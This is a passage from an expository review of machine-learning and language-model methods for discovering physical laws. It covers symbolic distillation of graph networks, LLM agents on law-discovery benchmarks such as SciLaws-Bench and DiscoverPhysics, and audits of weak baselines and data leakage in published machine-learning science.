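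To test the formula outside its training range, the team removed the densest fifth of the halos, those with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure. They got a formula of the same form.

| Model | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula from that network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

In this case, the formula extracted from the network was less accurate than the network inside the training range but much more accurate outside it. The network could fit small irregularities in the training data, which were of no use for denser halos, while the formula was too rigid to fit those irregularities.

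However, all the halos came from one simulation at one moment in time, so the test does not show whether the formula holds at other times or in the real universe. It also does not show that cosmologists have a use for the formula. Cranmer and colleagues left the detailed physical interpretation to a later study.

### Gravitation from thirty years of positions

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the two-stage method to the solar system. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, training on the first 30 years and validating on the last three. They gave each body one adjustable number in place of its known mass, and fitted these numbers during training together with the network's weights.

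The design included two of Newton's laws of motion. The network divided the total force on each body by the body's adjustable number, following the second law, F = ma. It calculated one force for each pair of bodies, applied it to one body and reversed its direction for the other, following the third law. It used only relative positions, so the location of the whole system in space did not matter. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not depend on the plane in which the planets orbit. They gave it distances as logarithms, which turn a power law into a straight line.

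PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas against the trained network's forces, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. The estimated masses at that stage were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons. As in the experiments on simulated planets, the motion of such a body contains hardly any information about its mass.

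The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The network's errors scattered around the true law, and a short formula could not reproduce the scatter.

The data were cleaner than Kepler's. The positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates them from orbits already fitted to observations using the known laws of gravity. Even so, the method could not have detected the failure of Newton's law at Mercury. That discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century, or about 13 in 30 years, and the network's accelerations were wrong by around 0.2%, which is far too much to detect such a small effect.

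Lemos and colleagues suggest that the formula, unlike the network, could describe the motion of galaxies. They did not test this, and Newton's law gives the wrong answer for galaxies unless one adds dark matter or changes the law. The formula is easy to apply at any distance, but the data behind it come only from the solar system.

### Building in the conservation of energy

A network can also learn an energy instead of forces, as interatomic potentials do. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a single function H gives the total energy for any positions q and momenta p, and its slopes determine the motion:

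dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

In a Hamiltonian network, the output is the number H, and the computer obtains the motion from these two equations. The energy then stays constant whatever the weights are:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

An ordinary network could predict that a planet slowly gains energy and escapes. A Hamiltonian network can still learn the wrong energy function, but its predictions will conserve that function, apart from small numerical errors.

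Cranmer and colleagues built a version in which H is a sum of one term for each body and one for each pair, so symbolic regression can work on the pair term alone. For charged particles, it found 0.0019q₁q₂/r plus terms that don't affect the motion. Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, and q₁q₂/r is the correct form for electrical energy.

The built-in law helps most when it suits the system. On springs in two dimensions, the Hamiltonian network's error was 0.016, compared with 0.045 for the graph network with penalised messages. On damped springs, which lose energy, the Hamiltonian network did slightly worse, with an error of 0.35 against 0.30. Other factors also matter, because it did much worse on charges in three dimensions (3.5 against 0.94), where energy is conserved.

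### Whether the search already contains the law

One objection to these successes is that people supply the law and the computer only fills in the details. The best-known dispute is over a 2009 study in which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied symbolic regression to recorded motions of pendulums and other devices. They reported that their program found conserved energies and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

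In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012), two mathematical researchers dispute this. A program that looks for conserved quantities needs a score that rejects trivial answers, since the number 7 is conserved in every experiment. Schmidt and Lipson's score compared how two measured variables x and y change relative to each other with a ratio calculated from the candidate formula f. In their published definition for systems with more than two variables, that ratio is

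(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

Factoring dx/dy out of the numerator leaves the denominator, so the ratio equals dx/dy for every f, and every formula would get a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer checked this on Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of an oscillator, and all the formulas they tried got the same score.

Since the program did find energies, Hillar and Sommer infer that it must have used a somewhat different score. Their reconstruction comes in two versions that differ by a sign. If x is a position and v its velocity, one version favours formulas for which

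(dv/dt)(∂f/∂v) + v(∂f/∂x) = 0

They point out that this follows from Hamilton's equations. The other version, for ordinary kinetic energy, amounts to Newton's second law. They conclude that the score contained the physics the program was supposed to discover.

The objection is strongest for the second version. With a single moving part, the equation above requires only that f not change over time, which is what "conserved" means, so it assumes no mechanics. With several parts, the equation is stricter, because it must hold for one part by itself while the parts exchange energy. The reconstruction is also a guess about a program they did not write, although it explains why the program found the energy of a double pendulum but not its Lagrangian, a related function that this score would miss. *Science* rejected their comment.

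Every method must assume something, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies and Lemos and colleagues acknowledge. A more useful test is whether the same set-up would have found a different law if nature had followed one. The graph network passes this test, because one design recovered the force laws for springs, charges and two kinds of attraction. Newton's second and third laws hold in all these cases, so building them in does not favour an inverse-square law. SINDy passes the test only for laws that its library can express.

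### A program that defines mass and energy

Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, went further and had the program derive even the concepts of mechanics itself. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and orbiting bodies. It started with only positions, distances, spring lengths and time. It works on one experiment at a time and stores what it finds for use in the others.

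The simplest concept the program defines is velocity, the change in position over time. To measure mass, it can hang a ball from a standard spring and record how far the spring stretches, or attach the ball to a spring and record how fast it oscillates. The first method gives gravitational mass and the second gives inertial mass. The program finds that the two agree and keeps one. Reusing such concepts, it finds that total kinetic energy stays constant in collisions. This fails when a spring is attached, so the program searches for a simple term that would repair the law and finds the energy stored in the spring. Adding further terms for gravity eventually gives the general conservation of energy, and a similar process leads to Newton's second law.

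On average, the program produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws within 1,200 attempts. One short general law can replace many long specific ones. For example, the full equation of motion for a ball attached to a spring on a slope is a long expression involving the slope's angle. A direct search would be unlikely to find this equation, but the program gets it by applying Newton's second law.

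This is a good answer to the claim that people always supply the form of the law. Lemos and colleagues had to assume F = ma, and here the program found it. But Fang and colleagues describe their system as having no prior physical knowledge, which is too strong:

- They told it that the world consists of balls, springs and planes, and which spring is attached to which ball.
- Its formulas can use rates of change over time and over space. The second of these turns an energy into a force in one step.
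- It has a ready-made category for properties that belong permanently to an object, which is where mass and spring stiffness go.
- It has another for sums over all objects of one type, which suits total momentum and total energy.
- A law must state either that some quantity stays constant or that some expression equals zero.

Newtonian mechanics is short in this language. Aristotle had most of the same observations, but it took two thousand years to find out that position, time and permanent properties of objects were the right starting points. The simulations also contained only spring forces and gravity, so the program was never tested on whether it could discover that a sliding object stops because of friction. The program's two kinds of mass agreed because the simulator used one number for both, whereas physicists had to establish the equality by experiment. The 50 general laws are also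 many more than a mechanics textbook needs, so a reader still has to pick out the important ones.

### Laws for steel, lithium and rubber

Engineers need formulas, called constitutive laws, for how a material responds to force at different temperatures and speeds of deformation. They use them, for instance, to predict whether a car body will withstand a crash. For many materials no theory supplies such a law, so experts have written formulas by hand and fitted them to experiments. These formulas often fail outside the conditions they were fitted to.

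In September 2026, a team at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo published GraphED, a new method for finding formulas, in *Science Advances*. According to the news report *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律* (陈, 2026), GraphED stores a formula as a graph instead of a tree. The points are operations and variables, and the connections carry the constants, some of which may differ between materials. GraphED can therefore search the data for several materials at once for a form that suits them all, while fitting separate constants for each. Simple templates keep it from producing deeply nested expressions.

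Hooke's law has the same structure, since every spring follows the same formula with its own stiffness. Requiring one form to fit many materials is a stricter test than fitting a separate formula to each, because a formula that fits the quirks of one dataset is unlikely to fit the next. But an engineer still has to test a new alloy to find its constants before the formula can predict its behavior.

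The team applied GraphED to real measurements of alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-extended rubber, and 陈 reports that its formulas did better than the traditional ones in every case. 陈 also calls the formulas general, but gives no error figures, describes no test at temperatures or speeds beyond those of the experiments, and mentions no engineers who use them yet. As evidence that a computer can find a law nobody knew, GraphED is stronger than the dark-matter formula in that its data came from real materials, but weaker in that the dark-matter formula has published results from outside its training range.

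Work on such methods continues in materials science and chemistry. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) cites several recent studies that combine graph networks with symbolic regression, including two on predicting the properties of materials.

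## Language models that propose laws

In symbolic regression, a person has to choose the operations, the library of terms and often the variables. A language model can make some of these choices because its training text covers symmetries, conservation laws and how scientists have handled similar data. In LLM-SR, for example, the model proposes a formula, a numerical routine fits the constants, and the model uses the errors to revise the formula. In some tests, a language model can also request new measurements from a simulator. A language model that uses tools to carry out such a cycle by itself is called an agent.

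Unlike a fitted network, these formulas have the form of a law. It is less clear how often they are right, and whether the agent can tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Setting up the search

*Think like a Scientist* (Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes KeplerAgent, an agent that uses other programs to write equations. It analyzes the data, then decides how to set up PySR or a version of SINDy. If the data oscillate, for example, it can restrict PySR to formulas of the form sin(f(x)), so that PySR only has to find f.

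One of its tools looks for symmetries. It fits a small neural network to the rates of change and then finds transformations that are consistent with the network's predictions. Suppose a system has two variables, x and y, and the tool finds that rotating the point (x, y) rotates its rate of change by the same angle. The linear terms must then have the form

dx/dt = ax + by and dy/dt = −bx + ay

which leaves two constants to find instead of four. The damped oscillator that SINDy recovered has this form, with a = −0.1 and b = 2.

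Yang and colleagues tested KeplerAgent on ten systems of two differential equations each. It found 75% of the equations from clean data and 45% from noisy data. PySR alone found 40% and 15%, and LLM-SR found 30% and 10%. The researchers deliberately focused on systems whose physical structure narrows the search, which suits KeplerAgent.

A second test used 111 equations from the AI Feynman collection, rearranged so that a model could not reproduce the textbook version from memory. For instance, Newton's law of gravitation could become a formula for the distance r.

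| Method | Correct formulas | Average squared error, relative to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| PySR alone | 37.8% | 0.282 |
| LLM-SR | 31.5% | 0.009 |
| KeplerAgent, one run | 35.1% | 0.150 |
| KeplerAgent, best of three runs | 42.3% | 0.121 |

LLM-SR found the fewest correct formulas but had by far the smallest error. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because LLM-SR scores candidates by their error alone. When it cannot find the right formula, it returns a wrong one that fits well. PySR also rewards short formulas, so it may return one that fits badly. A few very bad predictions can also dominate these average errors. The results in the last row are slightly too favorable, because the researchers picked the run with the lowest test error out of three.

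### Better software around the same model

The only language model in that comparison was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. Later scores on the same 111 equations are much higher, and the software around the model accounts for a large part of the improvement. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026) reports on SRHarness, a system from Tsinghua University that gives the language model standard tools for fitting and searching. SRHarness stores every candidate formula with its test results, so the model does not depend on its conversation history. It also controls when a long search continues, branches or restarts.

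With a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, SRHarness recovered 93.7% of the equations. The best earlier method had recovered 62.2%. The Tsinghua team then removed the scientific background and the names of the variables, so that the model saw only columns of numbers:

| System, without names or background | Equations recovered |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.7% |
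| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 68.5% |
| SRHarness with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73.0% |

Better software therefore helped the DeepSeek model about as much as replacing it with GPT-5.5 did. Without the names, SRHarness found 23 fewer equations. A physicist would also use the names, as the example of the beam and the exam scores showed, so using this knowledge is legitimate in practice. But in a test of discovery, it is hard to distinguish from remembering the answer.

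SRHarness also did well outside the training range. With a slightly newer DeepSeek model, its accuracy was 95.5% inside the range and 92.4% outside it on a related set of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Fitted networks usually lose far more accuracy outside their training range.

### Altered textbook laws

Another way to keep models from reciting an answer is to change the law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of problems, with 324 tasks based on altered laws from 12 areas of physics. A task might make gravity proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and submits a formula. According to *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), leading models of the time solved roughly 30% of *NewtonBench*'s complex tasks, and even slight noise halved their performance.

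*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) used some of these tasks to study how agents choose their measurements. A conventional program picked most of the inputs, and the language model proposed laws. On tasks of medium difficulty, with the older model GPT-4.1 and a tool for running code, the average number of measurements fell from 43 to 9. The formulas' predictions became much more accurate, with the average error on a logarithmic scale falling from 0.63 to 0.15. But the share of laws recovered rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%, and that gain came from two of the twelve areas.

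Careful choice of inputs may not explain the improvement either, since random inputs worked about as well as those on which the candidate laws disagreed most. The program also gave the model automatic power-law fits, which the freely working agents did not receive.

### Competing with published formulas

Altered textbook laws are artificial, and the data in those tasks were free of noise. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced SciLaws-Bench, which draws on current research. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, with about 8 million data points, and each problem comes with published formulas. The team tested fourteen language models, which could run code and had up to 30 turns per problem.

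In one half of the benchmark, the agent receives real data and tries to beat the published formulas on held-out data. Some of the tests are interpolation, but others use a wider range of inputs, a later period or new materials. One problem provides data on how eleven crystals bend light of different colours, and tests the formula on three other crystals. The constants may differ between crystals but the form must be the same, as in the GraphED work on steel and rubber. For most measures of error, the score is

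score = 100 × (1 − ½ × error of the new formula / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of zero. A score of 50 therefore matches the best published formula, and 100 is a perfect prediction.

GPT-6 averaged 51.3, GPT-5.5 50.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 48.9. The other eleven models averaged between 20.6 and 47.4. GPT-6's results varied widely between problems. On the 46 problems whose published formula no model could recall, it clearly beat that formula 59% of the time, roughly matched it 17% of the time and did worse 24% of the time. An agent that beats the published formula on more than half of such problems could be useful to scientists, if its own formulas make scientific sense.

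To check this, Huang and colleagues scored each formula against requirements taken from the papers, such as how it should behave at the limits of its range. They also rejected formulas that were really lookup tables or had too many fitted constants. GPT-6 met 83% of the requirements on average. But in one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

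Better fit was a poor guide to validity. Huang and colleagues compared 9,279 pairs of models, each pair on the same problem. The formula that fitted better was also more valid in only 53.6% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. They counted ties in validity as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50% if ties are common. When the difference in fit was at least 40 points, agreement rose to 66.4%. A scientist who ranks proposed laws by their error will therefore often prefer the less valid one, much as ranking the orbit networks by error would have favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

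### What the models remember

In the other half of SciLaws-Bench, the correct answer is known. Huang and colleagues had language models propose a change to a published formula, usually an extra term, and used the changed formula to run a simulator. For example, the new term in a formula for the strength of earthquake shaking describes energy that the rock absorbs with distance. The constants and the noise come from real data. An agent starts with no observations and can make only a limited number of measurements.

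A separate model grades each answer. An answer gets 50 points for the published part of the formula, 75 if it also includes most of the new terms, and 100 for the whole law. GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 42% of problems, and partial credit brought its average score to 72.5.

The team also tested how many of the formulas each model could already give without data. They gave each model only the names of the inputs and the output and asked for the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched the best published formula. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44%.

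Memory helped the models find the published part of a hidden law but not the new part. On average, the models found the published part in 92% of the problems whose formula every model remembered, and in 61% of those whose formula no model remembered. They found the whole law in 12% to 13% of problems, whether or not they remembered the formula. GPT-6 did nearly as well on the unfamiliar problems (39%) as overall, so memory cannot explain most of its success.

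On real data, the models beat the published formula in 36% of problems when they did not recall it and in 12% when they did. Well-known formulas probably became well known because they fit, which leaves little room for improvement. GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and matched its accuracy. No model recalled the published formula for the efficiency of industrial chillers, and GPT-5.5 found a new one that scored 81.

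Some hidden laws may have been impossible to recover. All fourteen models found the published part of one law, a variant of the Beer–Lambert law for how a substance absorbs light, but none found the rest. Huang and colleagues limited the noise relative to the whole signal, and an added term can be much smaller than the whole signal. If the term changes the output by a tenth of the typical noise and the agent takes 100 measurements, Aguilar and colleagues' formula for telling two candidates apart gives at most a 69% chance of choosing correctly. An agent can improve its odds by measuring where the added term is largest, but it must first propose that the term exists.

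### Choosing the best candidate

An agent usually tries many formulas before it submits one. For the real-data problems with a single set of constants, Huang and colleagues also scored the formulas that the agents tried but did not submit. The best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 14 points higher, on average, than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Even an agent that made the best possible choice from the data it had would lose some points, because the researchers picked the best formula using held-out data that the agent never saw.

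They then had GPT-5.4-mini solve each of the 118 problems many times and choose among its own answers. When it had 20 answers to choose from instead of 5, the best fit among them rose by 4.5 points and the best validity by 5.3, but the scores of the answers it chose rose by less than 2 points on each measure. When it chose from five answers, 60% of the time another answer was at least as good as its choice on both measures and better on one, so it was not trading fit for validity.

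So generating more candidates with a weaker model achieves little unless something other than the model can judge them. In real research, scientists could judge them by taking a new measurement outside the original range. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with GPT-6, but its much smaller gap suggests that it would choose better.

### Invented worlds

SciLaws-Bench identifies the relevant variables for the agent. Wiemann and colleagues give no such help in *DiscoverPhysics*, a set of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. In one, the particles periodically switch between attracting and repelling each other. Others have several kinds of particle, extra dimensions of space or invisible particles that act like dark matter. The agent is told only that the laws may differ from our own. In each round, it places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and receives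 noisy measurements of their later positions and velocities. At the end, it submits a short explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion.

To pass, it must meet two criteria:

- **Prediction:** the squared error for new particles must be below 10% of the variance of their positions, which corresponds to an R² above 0.9.
- **Explanation:** a separate language model must give the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1, using a scoring guide that experts wrote for that world.

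The prediction and explanation tests are both needed, because a flexible formula can fit the paths for the wrong reasons, and a correct idea can come with a useless equation.

Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed half of the worlds when it had five attempts at each and needed only one success, and 26.4% with a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 36.4% with five attempts and 21.7% with one. The single-attempt figures are closer to what a scientist would experience, since nobody can say which of five explanations of an unknown world is right.

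GPT-5.5's prediction error was nevertheless about a fifth of Claude's. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its error continued to fall. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it tends to settle on a type of law early and then adjust the constants. Claude's explanations kept improving with up to 16 rounds, and it also gained more than GPT-5.5 did from choosing its own experiments instead of receiving random ones.

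Even the best models regularly failed when they had to infer something hidden, such as a third kind of particle. Le Verrier could infer Neptune from a discrepancy because he already trusted the law. In an invented world, an agent has to find the law and the hidden body together, so it can mistake the body's effects for part of the law. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. One agent missed that the force changed with time because it had measured at too few moments.

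These results probably understate what current agents can do, because the researchers used default reasoning settings and newer versions of both leading models now exist. Agents also improve when they can keep notes. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn past experiments into short written lessons, then gave them to a second model before its next attempt. In two of the worlds, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation scores rose from 0.52 to 0.85 and from 0.58 to 0.92. However, the lessons came from earlier runs in the same worlds, so they may have contained parts of the answer.

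### From a law to its mechanism

An agent can also find the correct law without finding what produces it, as Kepler did. The Tsinghua team built a second benchmark, MechBench, to measure this difference. According to 机器之心, the team created 512 unfamiliar problems by changing 16 known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science in scientifically meaningful ways. The agent sees only a system's outward behaviour and must submit both the law that describes it and the mechanism that produces it.

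The benchmark checks a mechanism using a quantity that the law alone does not determine. For example, Kepler's laws describe a planet's path, and the test quantity might be its acceleration towards the Sun. The team also searched for rival mechanisms that would produce the same observations and removed problems where they found one, so low scores are less likely to come from ambiguous data.

These are the results on a core set of 80 problems, with both models working in Codex:

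| Model | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism wrong although the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.0% | 13.75% | 64.3% of those cases |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 47.5% | 43.1% of those cases |

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 13.75% of the mechanisms, and 45% when the researchers gave it the correct law. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the law, but even with the law it failed on more than half of the problems. GPT-6 Astra more than tripled the earlier model's score on mechanisms. On the hardest problems, with five changes to the familiar mechanism, it recovered half of the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

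The percentages also imply that GPT-6 Astra found 58 laws and 38 mechanisms, but found both in only 33 problems. In the other five problems where it found the mechanism, it got the law wrong, perhaps because it made a mistake in working out the mechanism's consequences, so finding the law is evidently not always a step towards finding the mechanism.

A related benchmark, *ReplaySCM* (2026), tests whether language models can use records of interventions to work out which variables influence which, and by what rule. Leading models recovered part of the structure, but their predictions for new interventions were much worse when they were not told the order in which the variables act. The gap remained after the researchers added enough data to rule out every alternative explanation they could find, which suggests that, at least in this case, the models failed for reasons other than a lack of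 data.

### Deriving results from known theory

Physicists also need to work out what a known theory implies, and language models are now very good at this. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. One is to find the width of the first disturbances to appear in air flowing over a flat plate at a given speed, which requires solving the Navier–Stokes equations numerically. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Astra's answers cost less than three dollars each on average.

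At first Astra's score seemed to be nearly 90%. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the organisers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the errors were in the human solutions, and the experts who had written them agreed after checking.

Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. This problem reversed the task by giving a curve and asking for a differential equation that would produce it. Many equations can produce the same curve, as the example of the planet on a circular orbit showed, and only the person who set the problem knew which one was meant. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues add that the solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. One loosely worded problem is weak evidence, but the failure is consistent with the results on law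 discovery.

Derivation has an inherent advantage over induction, the search for a law from data, because the premises determine the answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues note that AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, by proving that solutions of these equations can break down in a finite time. The proof establishes what follows from equations that physicists have had since the nineteenth century, but it does not show that an agent could have found those equations from measurements of moving water.

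But the difference in scores exaggerates the difference in ability. Astra worked at its highest reasoning setting for up to eight hours on most problems in *TheoPhysEval*, while GPT-6 worked at a medium setting for at most 30 turns in SciLaws-Bench. Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can also make a model look worse than it is, and Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that other physics benchmarks contain inaccurate evaluations. A simulator's hidden law cannot be wrong, but a language model still has to judge whether a submitted formula matches it. In SciLaws-Bench, those judgments agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another, while *DiscoverPhysics* relied on a single judge.

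Scores fall again when an agent has to conduct a whole research project. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) sets 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research. The agent must review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The researchers read the leading agents' work and found few gaps in physics knowledge. The main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition.

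## Audits of published work and what they imply for scientific use

Most of the published evidence for fitted networks comes from papers in which the researchers chose the test, the competing method and the results to report. Auditors have found that much of this evidence is too favourable. In benchmarks such as SciLaws-Bench, by contrast, every model is tested on the same problems under the same rules.

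### Networks against slow solvers

Engineers simulate flowing air or water with a solver, a program that divides space into cells and solves the equations of motion step by step. A solver with fewer cells runs faster but is less accurate. Many researchers have trained networks to do the same job faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked whether the reported speedups were real.

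They looked for articles that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or cost with a standard solver's. They left out weather and climate. They also left out physics-informed networks, which train on the equation itself, because specialists already knew that these are slower than solvers. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and all the articles that cite two key papers, and found 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria. Of those 82 articles, 76 reported that machine learning had beaten the solver.

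McGreivy and Hakim then applied two rules to each of the 76:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- The solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

Researchers often broke the first rule by timing their network against the detailed simulation that had produced its training data. The network was less accurate than that simulation. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same solver could also run orders of magnitude faster with fewer cells, at lower accuracy.

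Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers, and the solver won seven of them. These are four of the ten:

| Network and problem | Reported result | Result with a better solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
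| DeepONet, a substance carried along by a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Correction network, the same model | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |

The ten articles are not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where conventional solvers are at their best. They also graded the articles themselves, although they wrote to the researchers first and changed seven entries after the replies. In a commentary responding to them, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), Johannes Brandstetter, whose own network was among the ten, accepts that fair comparison is a problem and asks for stronger benchmark problems.

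### Results that nobody reported

McGreivy and Hakim suspected that researchers were also leaving out bad results. They looked at 232 articles that cite the same well-known paper and include experimental results in their abstracts. Of these abstracts, 220 had only positive results, 12 had both positive and negative results, and none had only negative results.

They also compared the 76 articles with 60 articles on physics-informed networks. The researchers in this second group had used a solver to produce their reference solutions, so they must have known that the solver was faster. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts compared speed or the amount of computation, against 61 of the 76.

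The contrast is weaker evidence of biased reporting than it looks, because the 76 included only articles that compared speeds. Seven of the physics-informed articles made that comparison, and five of those seven put it in the abstract, which is close to the rate in the other group. The stronger evidence is that the remaining 53 never mentioned a disadvantage the researchers knew about. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence of bias, not proof.

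### Leaked test data

Leakage is a flaw in testing that occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is built. Suppose a medical researcher uses data from all the patients to pick the 20 genes that best distinguish sick from healthy ones, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. The test patients have already influenced the choice of genes, so the score will be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found such errors and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

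They divide leakage into three groups. In the first, the researchers did not keep training and test data properly apart. In the second, the model received an input it should not have had, such as a stand-in for the answer. In the third, the test data differ from the cases the scientific claim is about.

Leakage affects even prominent papers. A 2020 cancer study in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that 650 is a vast underestimate of the number of affected papers, because in many fields where researchers have looked systematically, most of the sampled studies had leakage.

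The count does not give an error rate for science as a whole. The share of papers with problems ranged from 18 of 122 in one survey of brain imaging to all 17 in one survey of satellite imaging, and reviewers may look where they already suspect trouble. The count also doesn't show how much each error mattered. To examine that, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four papers on predicting civil wars. After they removed the leakage, the complex models were no better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

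The audits imply that published scores on held-out data are often too high even for familiar conditions, so they are a poor starting point for guessing how a network will do in unfamiliar ones. Neither audit measured extrapolation directly. McGreivy and Hakim compared speeds, and most leakage inflates scores within the training range. The third group of leakage is the most relevant to extrapolation, because it includes a random split of materials offered as evidence about new elements.

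In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran a network designed to contain a Green's function, which describes how a system responds to a source at a single point and can be used to calculate the response to any other source. On every nontrivial problem, the errors in the replication were 1.8 to 40 times larger than the published ones. On a specially built problem, the network predicted almost perfectly, yet the Green's function inside it differed from the true one by 30% to 47% and lacked a symmetry that the true function has. A network designed to contain a law can therefore make excellent predictions even when the law it has learned is wrong.

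### Hogg and Villar's argument

The astronomer David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar, who both use machine learning, trace such problems to what its users accept as success (Hogg and Villar, 2024, *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*).

1. In machine learning, only the data exist. Nobody minds that very different weights give the same predictions, or that training stops before it reaches the best weights. An engineer can swap a network of 23 layers for one of 42 without any analysis.
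2. If only the data exist, the one remaining test of a model is how well it predicts held-out data.
3. Natural scientists mostly want to know about things behind the data, such as forces, energies or the interior of the Sun. They expect a theory to explain several kinds of data and to fit with other well-confirmed principles.
4. Machine learning is therefore safe in the parts of a project that only need a good description of data. It is risky where the result depends on what lies behind them.

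They imagine that Edwin Hubble had announced a network that predicts the redshifts of galaxies, rather than announcing that the universe is expanding. Nobody would have thought it important. Their other example is weaker, because it is doubtful that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets as accurately as Kepler's, as they say it did. The seven equally good methods of 1680 would have made the point better.

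The first two steps describe common practice, but not all of it. The researchers who searched networks for forces, or timed pendulums of new lengths, asked for more than held-out accuracy. Hogg and Villar acknowledge work on interpretable networks but see no consensus there. They also set aside practical questions, such as which protein might help to treat diabetes, where a good prediction may be enough. *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences* (2025) addresses their question and favours methods that produce formulas, but notes that physicists have only begun to use them.

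A mismatch of standards does not by itself make any result wrong. Hogg and Villar base their practical argument on two statistical harms that can both occur within the range of the training data.

### Emulators and surprising results

The first harm concerns emulators. Cosmologists compare their observations with simulations of many possible universes. Running every simulation would take too long, so they train an emulator on a limited number and use it to predict the results of the rest.

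Hogg and Villar imagine two experiments that both rely on emulators. Experiment A finds what everyone expected. Experiment B finds something startling about the masses of neutrinos, but a small error in its emulator might explain the result. Repeating either analysis with full simulations would be very expensive, and funders would pay to repeat only B. An equally large error in A would go uncorrected because it led to the expected answer. This confirmation bias operates even if the emulators are equally good.

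Hogg and Villar argue that an emulator reduces the computation needed for the original analysis but not for checking it. This is their reply to the objection that full simulations also take too much computation to repeat. An emulator also doesn't exactly reproduce the simulation, as researchers have shown by finding small changes to the input that cause errors in its output.

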